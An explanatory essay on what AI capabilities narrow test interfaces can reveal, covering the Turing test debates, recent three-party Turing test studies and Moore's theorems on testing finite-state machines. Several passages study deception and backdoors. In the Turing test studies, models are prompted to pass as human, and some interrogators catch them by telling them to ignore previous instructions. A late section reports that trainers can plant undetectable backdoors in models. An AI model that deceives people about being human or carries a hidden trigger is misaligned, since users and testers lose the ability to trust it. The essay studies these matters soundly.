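# Which AI capabilities can be tested through narrow interfaces, and which need interaction with the world

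## What a test interface is and how interfaces differ

Companies, governments and researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find out what those systems can do. Most tests use text. A tester sends a written question, the system returns a written answer, and a person or a program scores the answer. Such tests are inexpensive, and another laboratory can repeat them with the same questions. But they differ from much of the work that people now give AI systems, which may last for days, involve customers and colleagues, or require moving money or materials. How much a tester can learn about that work from a text test depends partly on the channel between tester and system.

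*Interface* here means everything through which a tester and a system affect each other: the inputs, the permitted outputs, the number of turns, and any memory that carries over between turns. A narrow interface carries little information or allows few kinds of action. The most common example is one text question with one text answer.

### The parts of a test

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of such a model as a mathematical function. Its input is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a score for every token that could come next. Separate software splits the tester's text into tokens and uses the scores to pick the next token. This choice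 usually involves chance, so the system can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

The *prompt* is the text given to the model. It is distinct from the problem itself. Adding 23 and 34 is a problem, and "What is 23 + 34?" is one of many possible prompts for it. A *benchmark* is a set of problems and a rule for turning the answers into a *score*, such as the percentage correct.

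An *agent* is an AI system that acts over many steps, using tools or controls, towards a goal. It consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that connects the model to the task. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, writes the loop as follows:

cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ∼ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ∼ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

At each step, the harness builds a context by selecting from the current state, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The model receives only this context and samples an action in response. The harness then carries out the action, collects an observation and updates the state, and a separate procedure decides when to stop. Because the harness limits what the model receives, a restrictive one can hold down the score of a capable model, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns.

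*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, defines the other parts of a test. A *trial* is one attempt at a task, a *transcript* is the full record of the trial, a *grader* is the logic that scores the trial, and the *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A tester who receives only the agent's text cannot check that claim.

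A test is *static* if its inputs are fixed beforehand, and *interactive* if later inputs depend on what the system has done.

### Capability, performance and disposition

A score records performance on particular occasions, but most readers want to know whether a model has a lasting capability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that inferring capability from performance already presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable at a task. Harding and Sharadin's theory is roughly that a model has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they treat models as things without agency.

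Their running example is a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the capability. Test conditions can also keep a language model from showing what it can do. Including worked examples in the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, raises scores on many tasks without changing the model. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a system to perform as well as it can.

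"Reliably" also needs a number. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of its trials at some task. The chance that at least one of three trials succeeds is about 98%, which is the relevant figure for a programmer who can discard bad attempts. A company that lets the agent answer its customers cares instead about the chance that all three succeed, which is about 42%.

A system's *disposition*, or propensity, is what it tends to do, and it can make the system perform a task badly even when the system has the capability to do it well. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. The bias leads it to make poor assignments, although it finds the best ones when those factors are absent.

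Capability and propensity are modelled differently. Psychologists commonly model the chance of success on a test item as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the item, a is the sharpness of the transition, and σ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, so that success is likely only between the limits. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too cautious takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to calculate the averages. In experiments on six families of language models, estimates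 of capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. However, the researchers had to write deliberately easy questions to make the propensities visible, and on ordinary benchmarks other factors tend to obscure them.

### When an interface suffices

An interface *suffices* for a capability when systems that differ in the capability get different results through it, and systems that do not differ get the same results. Each half has a precedent in the theory of psychological testing. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. The other half resembles what psychologists call measurement invariance, for which *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* gives Mellenbergh's formula:

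f(Y | Z = z) = f(Y | Z = z, X = x)

Here Z is the attribute, Y the results, X any other property of the test takers, and f a probability distribution. Among test takers with the same level of the attribute, X makes no difference to the results. For an AI system, Z would be the capability, and X might be skill at multiple-choice questions or earlier exposure to the answers. Since outputs vary by chance, "the same results" means the same distribution over many trials.

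If a test has a pass mark, every breach of the definition involves one of two errors. Either a system passes without the capability, or a system fails despite having it. When two systems differ in the capability but get the same result, either both pass, including the one that lacks it, or both fail, including the one that has it. When two systems don't differ in the capability but get different results, the error is the fail if both have it and the pass if both lack it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the two errors with a student who cheats and a student who knows the material but fails from nerves. They think language model researchers look for the cheat far more often than for the nervous student.

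A system can pass a test without having the capability, through luck, memory or coincidence. Repeated testing makes passing by luck unlikely. A system that guesses on ten questions with four options each gets them all right about once in a million attempts. But repetition doesn't rule out memory or coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would give the correct answer every time without doing any addition.

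Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, describes a less artificial case. Several language models read a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and correctly inferred that a character who saw only the label would expect chocolate. When the story made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, models still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. These were early models, so the result can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The testers exposed the error by changing the wording of the story while keeping the same interface. A flawed test therefore doesn't show that its interface is inadequate, since that conclusion would have to hold for every test the interface permits.

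A model can fail a test because of the interface even when it has the capability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. One was to ask which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and require the answer 1 or 2. The other was to compare the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, which suggests that some models were sensitive to the grammar but had trouble with the question about it. A tester who can see only a model's text can't compare these probabilities and would record a failure.

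More ordinary causes are also common. Anthropic reports that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, required a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checked one particular location. It says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model. In another of its examples, a simulated flight booking, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure, although the customer would have had a better result than the test's designers intended.

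A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 single-turn benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a task structure or score format produced more similar rankings than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing. One well-known measure of social bias produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. We would expect this pattern if the format were acting as an X in the formula above. The study also found that tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often produced rankings about as similar as those from tests of the same capability. This is harder to interpret, since a developer who improves a model's reasoning may well also improve its knowledge.

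### Six ways in which interfaces vary

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) classifies tests by features including whether the response is free or chosen from a list, whether there is one turn or several, and whether the inputs come from a fixed dataset or arise during the exchange. Six properties matter most for what an interface can reveal.

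- **Information per turn.** An answer to a question with four options carries at most two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. A page of prose or a minute of video carries thousands of times more.
- **Number of turns.** With a single turn, the system has no opportunity to respond to the consequences of its answer.
- **Who chooses what is asked or observed.** A tester may fix every question in advance or choose each one in the light of the last answer. The system may also have to decide for itself where to look.
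- **Memory.** The system may start each turn afresh, receive the whole history, or have to keep its own notes.
- **Whether the world waits.** In chess without a clock the position stays put while a player thinks. Traffic does not.
- **Whether actions can be undone.** A tester can restart a simulation, but nobody can unsend a letter.

An interface's width is separate from its interactivity. Chess by post is narrow because a typical position offers a few dozen legal moves, so a move carries only about five bits. It is still interactive, since every move depends on the opponent's reply. A test in which a system receives a thousand pages of court papers and writes one long opinion is wide but not interactive.

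### One shop, four interfaces

Suppose that someone wants to know whether an AI system could run a small shop. The table sets out four hypothetical tests.

| | Multiple-choice question on pricing | Written business plan | Turn-based simulation | Real shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information per turn | Two bits out | Many pages out | A sales report in, a few orders out | Messages, images, accounts; almost any action |
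| Turns | One | One | One per simulated week | No fixed number |
| Who chooses what the system observes | The tester | The tester | The system, from the designer's menu | The system, other people and chance |
| Memory | None needed | None needed | Past sales, own notes | Accounts, letters, promises |
| World changes during thought | No | No | No | Yes |
| Undoing an action | Nothing to undo | Nothing to undo | The tester can restart | Often impossible |

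The question might describe a shop that buys honey at £5 a jar and sells 100 jars a week at £6, losing ten of those sales for each 50p rise in price, and ask whether £6, £7, £8 or £9 earns the most. The answer is £8, which brings in £180 a week after the cost of the honey, against £160 at £7 or £9. A series of such questions would show whether the system can work out a margin. But the question states how price affects sales, which a shopkeeper has to discover, and it already identifies price as what needs attention.

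Asking for a business plan removes that help. The system has to work out that rent, opening hours, suppliers and spoilage matter, and keep the figures consistent over many pages. But if it assumes that 60 people a week will buy honey at £8, the grader can judge only whether that looks reasonable, because the test doesn't show how many people would buy it.

In the simulation, the system sets the price at £8 and sells 35 of its 60 jars. It then has to work out why, perhaps by trying £7 the following week, and deal with the 25 left over. If it ordered too much in the second week, it may have no cash in the fifth. Two systems that wrote equally good plans can get different results here, because one revises its assumptions and the other keeps ordering 60 jars. The simulation cannot produce an event that its designer left out. The designer wrote the rule for demand and the list of permitted actions,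 and the simulated customers wait until the system decides.

In a real shop, the freezer can fail overnight, the supplier can deliver the wrong jars, or a customer can say that the honey made her child ill. The system has no list of possible responses to choose from. Delay can do harm, and a refund is hard to recover. People also adapt to what the shop does, so if it gives discounts to customers who complain, more of them will complain. Only this interface shows whether the system can handle such problems.

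The real shop can also be inadequate where the other interfaces fall short. A well-run shop can lose money because the council has closed the road, and a badly run one can prosper because its only competitor has shut. Two equally capable systems would then get different results, which violates the second half of the definition, and few testers can afford to open fifty shops and average the takings. Takings also depend on the system's disposition. A system that sells honey below cost to anyone who asks may be unable to work out a margin, or it may work it out correctly and give in anyway. The accounts would look the same, and the quickest way to find out which is true is to ask the system the multiple-choice question.

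## Can typed conversation reveal intelligence in general?

The four tests of the shop concerned a single job, but some philosophers and computer scientists claim that a typed conversation can show whether a system is intelligent at all. This claim goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a 1950 essay by the British mathematician Alan Turing.

### Turing's premises

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room, then says which is the person. If interrogators cannot reliably tell, the machine passes.

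The case for this game rests on three premises. One is that words can reveal thinking. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would have worked as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. The poet answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Each follow-up question depends on the previous answer, so a student who had only memorised a few remarks about the poem would soon be unable to answer.

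Turing also thought that questions could cover almost any field of human activity. His examples include writing a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, adding 34,957 to 70,764, and choosing a move in a chess endgame. He thought the body should not count, and typed messages hide looks, voices and strength. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

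Turing considered passing his test sufficient evidence of thinking but not necessary for it, because he accepted that a machine might think so differently from people that it would lose the game. His critics therefore have to show either that a machine could pass without thinking, or that passing demonstrates something narrower than it seems to. Turing also wrote little about intelligence in general in his essay, and later readers made most of the connection between it and the test. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in the essay after the title.

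### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the premise about words. Two people can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined programmers who store in a machine every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line.

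Such a machine would reply sensibly to everything, but only by matching strings. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. A longer test doesn't avoid the problem, because the programmers can extend the table. A wider interface doesn't avoid it either, at least in principle, because a robot's cameras and motors also have a finite number of distinguishable states, and a table could list what to do in each sequence of them.

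The table would be impossibly large, however. Suppose that the interrogator's keyboard has 30 symbols: 26 letters, a space, a full stop, a comma and a question mark. The number of different messages of 55 characters is

30⁵⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸¹

and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The question "Which of your teachers at school did you like the most?" is 55 characters long. Most strings of that length are gibberish, but an interrogator is free to type gibberish, and the table needs a sensible reply to that too. Even if interrogators kept to proper English, the table would not be feasible. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. On that figure the number of plausible messages passes 10⁸⁰ at about 270 characters, which is a short paragraph.

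In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this fact to defend the test. In an interactive proof, a questioner becomes almost certain of a claim by asking unpredictable questions that a cheat would be very unlikely to answer correctly. Shieber argued that conversation can work the same way, provided the machine's storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's does. A machine within that limit cannot store a reply to everything the interrogator might type, so if it keeps answering sensibly, it must be producing its replies some other way.

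Drew McDermott, also a computer scientist, agreed in a 2014 paper on table-lookup programs that nobody could build the table, but he questioned Block's verdict on it. If researchers had a working program of a human mind, they could in principle convert it automatically into a table by computing all its replies in advance. McDermott argued that anyone who credited the original program with mental states should be willing to credit the table with them too.

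The argument from size shows that the test can still provide evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't refute Block's point about principle. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who also commented on Daily Nous, calls the size of the table "beside the point". If an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, being intelligent can't just mean producing it. That seems correct as a claim about what the word "intelligent" means. But a tester usually wants to know about a particular machine, and can rule out a complete table based on its size, without looking inside the machine.

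Size alone does not rule out other mechanisms that nobody would call intelligent. A table of the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ rows, but a short program can compute every sum with a few rules for carrying. The program isn't intelligent, even though it hasn't memorised the sums. Maudlin regards language models similarly, as unintelligent systems of practical size that generally give good answers. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

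### Questions about a human life

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French accepted that a machine able to pass the test would be intelligent, but objected that typed questions can test for more than intelligence. An interrogator could ask the human and the machine to rate, from 0 to 10, how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a glamorous film star. They could also rate how well a purse would serve as a weapon, or dry leaves as a hiding place. The interrogator would put the same questions to a sample of ordinary people before the test, then see whether the human's or the machine's ratings were closer to their averages.

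People have no rule for such ratings. They may dislike "Flugly" for a film star because it contains "ugly", but most would struggle to explain the exact number they chose. French argued that these judgements draw on a huge number of unconscious associations, which people acquire by living with a human body in a particular culture. The ratings given by a machine that had not lived such a life would reveal that it was not human.

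French himself concluded that this tests for humanness rather than intelligence. He described an island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone has seen. The islanders decide that a thing can fly if they cannot distinguish it from a seagull on radar, so bats and helicopters fail their test. In the same way, an intelligent machine could fail Turing's test because it had no opinion, or an odd one, about breakfast cereals. This limits what a tester can infer from a failure, but it does not weaken Turing's claim about a pass, because he never said that every thinking machine would pass.

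French also predicted that no machine without human experience would pass, but this looks less likely than it did in 1990. Language models learn from text written by people who have had such experience, and the text preserves many of the associations. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including word association, in 72,191 tests with both human and AI judges. The narrowing gap is evidence that machines can imitate much of this behaviour without having lived a human life. The study does not show how a model would do against an interrogator with French's list of questions and a table of averages.

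Other critics think that typed questions test too little of intelligence. According to HuffPost Greece's *Το λάθος του Άλαν Τούρινγκ*, the computer scientist Peter Denning argues in his book *Turing's Mistake* that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully but cannot describe to an apprentice how to do it. Denning thinks the same is true of practical skills in thousands of other fields, and of much common sense. His conclusion that machines cannot acquire such knowledge is contentious. But even if they can, a typed conversation showing that a system discusses the violin well gives very little evidence about whether it could play one.

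### Whether words need a body

Turing would probably have treated the violinist's skill with the bow like success in a beauty competition, as something physical that a test of thinking should ignore. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, denied that thinking and physical skill can be separated so easily. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he distinguished a verbal test, which he compared to correspondence with a pen pal, from the Total Turing Test. To pass the Total Turing Test, a system must also do what people can do with objects and with one another. For example, it would have to find an apple in a bowl of fruit and hand it over, as well as discuss apples.

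Harnad's reason was what he called the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would consist of more unknown symbols, so the learner could never connect a symbol to the thing it stands for, such as an apple. Harnad inferred that at least some symbols must get their meaning from an ability to recognise the things they stand for. A system that handles only text would lack this ability, so its words would mean something only to its readers.

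Harnad was building on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering Chinese notes with Chinese symbols. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, although he understands none of it. Harnad proposed that a robot's senses and movements could supply what the man's instructions lack.

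The best reply accepts the dictionary argument but questions what it implies for testing. Even if a system must have perceived apples to mean something by "apple", a tester doesn't necessarily have to watch it perceive them. A person's letters can be good evidence of what that person has experienced. Harnad suspected that only a system with robotic abilities could keep up a pen-pal correspondence for a lifetime, and if he was right, the correspondence would be an adequate test of grounding. Language models without robotic bodies now converse fluently, which counts against his suspicion, though no one has tested them over anything like a lifetime.

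In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that intelligence needs a body at all. They say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world mostly through text and synthesised speech. On their account, having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A tester could ask what happens to a lit candle under an upturned jar, then how the answer would change if the jar had a hole, and then if the whole arrangement were on the Moon. Consistently correct answers would show that the system's words correspond to how candles behave, whether or not that correspondence counts as meaning.

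The Hawking example does not fully support the comment's claim. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that Hawking did have a body, and that people who stress embodiment care about adapting to feedback from an environment, which does not require human limbs. Hawking's readers also knew that he had spent decades seeing and handling things. The alien is a better example because its correspondents know nothing about its body, though most of them would presumably assume that it had one.

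Only a practical point remains from Harnad's distinction. A conversation may be good evidence that a system understands talk about apples, but it is poor evidence that the system can peel an apple. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review that compares brains with artificial neural networks, describes an "embodied Turing test" in which AI systems would have to match the physical skills of living creatures. Robots would have to take this test, which would measure abilities that Turing deliberately left out.

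### Three-party tests of language models

For decades these arguments concerned machines that did not exist. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 33% of the judges at a competition that it was human while posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English. The philosopher Markus Pantsar told Elaph's *معركة خاسرة* (2026), a report on the history of the test, that this was unfair because the judges would excuse the program's faults as those of such a boy. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators who spoke to one witness at a time took OpenAI's language model GPT-4o for a human in 77% of cases, compared with 71% for real people.

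Turing's own version is harder to pass, because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen, could send up to 300 characters at a time, and had to decide which was the person after at most five minutes. The median game contained eight messages.

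The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games, a short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In others, a longer prompt also described a persona, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, and GPT-4o with the short prompt. The table shows the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

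| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Own rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time, so a machine passes if its rate is not reliably below 50%. Inattentive interrogators would therefore let any machine pass, but ELIZA's low score shows that these interrogators could detect a weak one. A machine can also pass because the sample is too small to detect a real difference. LLaMa's 45% among the undergraduates comes from 108 games, too few to exclude a true rate of 40%. GPT-4.5's pass doesn't depend on a small sample, since its rate was clearly above 50% in both groups. Strictly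 speaking, interrogators could distinguish it from people but drew the wrong conclusion, so reversing all their verdicts on it would have made them right 73% of the time.

Five minutes may have been too little time for interrogators to identify the machines, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and games of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%. ELIZA's rate fell to 17%. Nobody has yet shown what would happen over several hours, with expert interrogators, or with money at stake for a correct verdict.

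These results show that a language model can pass for a human stranger in a short typed chat, but the test is not enough to measure intelligence. GPT-4o and ELIZA, in the bottom two rows of the table, scored nearly the same, although GPT-4o can write programs and solve mathematical problems while ELIZA mostly turns the user's words into questions. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

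The persona prompt is further evidence of this, since it doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any better at reasoning. Interrogators' questions also had little in common with the sonnets and chess problems in Turing's essay. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style. Not knowing something was among the more reliable signs of a human. Turing had foreseen part of this, since he expected a machine in the game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

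Jones and Bergen nevertheless argue that the models cannot have succeeded through superficial tricks alone, because each had to seem more human than half of the real people it competed with. This doesn't quite follow, because if interrogators decide mainly by style, a model can win by having the more convincing style. The models did have to keep up a coherent conversation on topics the interrogator chose, which takes considerable ability, but few interrogators used their freedom to choose topics to find the limits of that ability.

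Interrogators were most accurate when they did something unexpected, either typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried this, and those who did may have been more skilful in other ways. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the models' training text is full of them. So the weakness lay at least partly in how people used the interface. An interrogator could have typed an original mathematical problem and questioned the witness about every step of the answer. According to Elaph, Pantsar's alternative is to place an AI system in an existing community, such as an online group of mathematicians, without telling the members, and to question them after some time. The exchange would still consist of typed messages, but the system would have to contribute to the group's work, which small talk does not require.

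### The dispute over general intelligence

Chen and colleagues argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They don't rely on a single test, and Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, lists three tiers of evidence that they consider. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that leading models meet the lower two tiers, and that it would be unfair to require the third because few people could meet it.

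People judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and success in solving problems, without looking inside one another's heads, and Chen and colleagues see no reason to treat machines differently. Turing had made much the same argument in answer to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard no one could be sure that anyone else thinks.

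Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects that the two cases differ. When a person reports pain, the listener also knows that the speaker has a nervous system, grew up learning what pain is, and belongs to a species for which pain has a use, so the words are only part of the evidence. A machine can produce the same words without any of this supporting evidence. Maudlin similarly argues that a glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocer's shop grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

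This is a good reason to demand more from a machine than from a person before drawing the same conclusion. Konigsberg does not propose ignoring what machines do. His complaint is that a correct answer may come from reasoning or from memory, and the answer alone does not show which. A tester can partly separate the two with text alone, by setting problems that did not exist when the developer trained the model. If the model solved many of them, its success would be hard to attribute to memory. It might still not solve them as people do. Maudlin thinks this matters because, on his view, people attribute intelligence to others on the assumption that others work in a similar way to themselves.

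Some of the disagreement is about what "general" covers. Chen and colleagues use a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling, since the definition refers to humans and controlling a body is something human minds do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog essay, criticises Chen and colleagues' comment for slipping from general intelligence to the more loaded term "artificial general intelligence", and concludes that the question itself is flawed. *Nature* has also published a reply whose title, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, rejects Chen and colleagues' conclusion outright.

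In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Any single score for it would be arbitrary, because there is no neutral way to weight the goals and environments. AI systems may also combine abilities in patterns that no human shows, with superhuman results in one task and a foolish error in the next. So even without a settled definition of intelligence, neither an odd mistake nor brilliant answers in a conversation can establish whether a system has broad ability.

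The IQ test is one example. People who do well on its puzzles may also do well at other things, which is why an employer might be interested in the score. Language models score above the human average, but the correlation comes from studies of humans and may not hold for AI. The same caution applies to typed conversation. A person who can explain over several pages how to run a shop has probably dealt with money, customers and late deliveries, so the explanation is some evidence that they could run one. Testers cannot assume the same of a language model. They would have to test a range of AI systems on both the conversation and the job, and compare the results.

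## What can be proved from inputs and outputs

Comparing many AI systems on both a conversation and a job would give statistical evidence. For simpler machines, mathematicians have proved exactly what a tester can learn from inputs and outputs alone. Some of their results also apply to trained neural networks, which include language models, and others apply only partly.

### Telling two states apart

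In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore published theorems about "Gedanken-experiments" (thought experiments) on finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of *states*. Each input produces an output and may move the machine to another state. A ticket barrier, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A ticket unlocks it, and a push then lets one passenger through and locks it again.

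Suppose a tester has the full plan of a machine with n states but doesn't know which of two states it is in. If any sequence of inputs would produce different outputs from those two states, then some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will. We can prove this by sorting the states into groups. The first round keeps two states together if no single input produces different outputs from them. The next round uses sequences of two inputs, then three, and so on. A longer sequence can separate two states that are still in the same group only if its first input leads to states that a shorter sequence separates. So once a round splits no group, no later round will. The first round produces at least two groups, each later round that splits a group adds at least one, and there can't be more than n groups, so the last split happens by round n − 1.

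A tester may be unable to find out which state a machine started in, even when some test can tell each pair of states apart. For example, suppose a machine has a red button, a blue button and a bulb. In state A only the red button makes the bulb flash, in state C only the blue button does, and in state B neither does. Pressing either button also puts the machine in state A. If the tester presses red first and sees no flash, the machine started in B or C, but it is now in A, so further presses can't show which. Pressing blue first leaves the tester unable to tell A from B for the same reason. The tester still knows the final state, and Moore proved that n(n − 1)/2 inputs are always enough to establish the final state of a machine with n states, provided that all the states are distinguishable.

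If the tester had two copies of the machine in the same starting state, they could press a different button on each. Language models make this easy because a tester can send the same text to the same model as often as necessary. There is no second copy of the real shop in the earlier example.

Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the number of its states has no known limit. For any experiment, some different machine would have given the same results. For example, if the tester tried sequences of up to 1,000 inputs, the other machine might count its inputs and behave differently from the 1,001st onward. A known limit removes this problem in principle, because a tester with enough fresh copies then has only a finite number of machines to tell apart.

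A language model on a digital computer does have a limit, because it can take in only so much text. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input limit of 100,000 tokens could receive 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different full-length texts. A guarantee that n − 1 inputs will settle a question is useless when n is that large. Nobody could carry out the sorting either, even though the developer has the complete plan of the model.

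Moore's machines also respond the same way every time, but language models usually don't, so one unusual output proves little and the tester has to compare how often each output occurs. Some testers can turn off random token selection, but then they are testing the model under conditions its users may never encounter.

### The combination lock

A lock with two buttons, 0 and 1, might open only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Someone who doesn't know the combination may have to try them all, and will need about half a million attempts on average. Yet the lock needs only 21 states, one for each number of correct presses so far, from 0 to 20.

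Moore's n − 1 theorem guarantees that a short input sequence distinguishes this lock from a box that never opens. That sequence is the combination, and the theorem doesn't help someone without a plan of the lock find it.

A success therefore proves much more than a failure. One success proves that the lock opens, but after a thousand failures more than 99.9% of the combinations are still untried. Similarly, a test can show that an AI system has a capability, once the tester has allowed for luck and memorised answers. Failing to find a capability doesn't show that it is absent unless the tester can try every relevant input or knows something about the machine besides its outputs, such as the size limit that rules out Block's table.

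Developers can build locks of this kind into neural networks. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it that a tester with a realistic amount of computing power could not find from inputs and outputs. A backdoor is a hidden response to inputs altered in a secret way.

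Capabilities that a model picks up in ordinary training are probably easier to find. Networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so a nearly right prompt often gets a partly right answer, which the tester can use to improve the prompt. This tendency doesn't guarantee that a particular search has gone far enough.

### Choosing the next question

Partial success helps a tester only if each attempt can depend on the result of the last. Suppose the lock clicks after each correct press and goes silent after the first wrong one, until someone resets it. A tester presses 0. If the lock clicks, the first digit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The tester finds each later digit the same way, by entering the known digits and guessing the next one. The lock opens after at most 20 failed attempts.

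Now suppose the tester has to write down every attempt beforehand. The tester can be sure of learning the last digit only if at least one attempt begins with the correct first 19 digits, and guaranteeing this takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 attempts. The lock clicks in both cases, so the whole saving comes from choosing each attempt after hearing the result of the last one.

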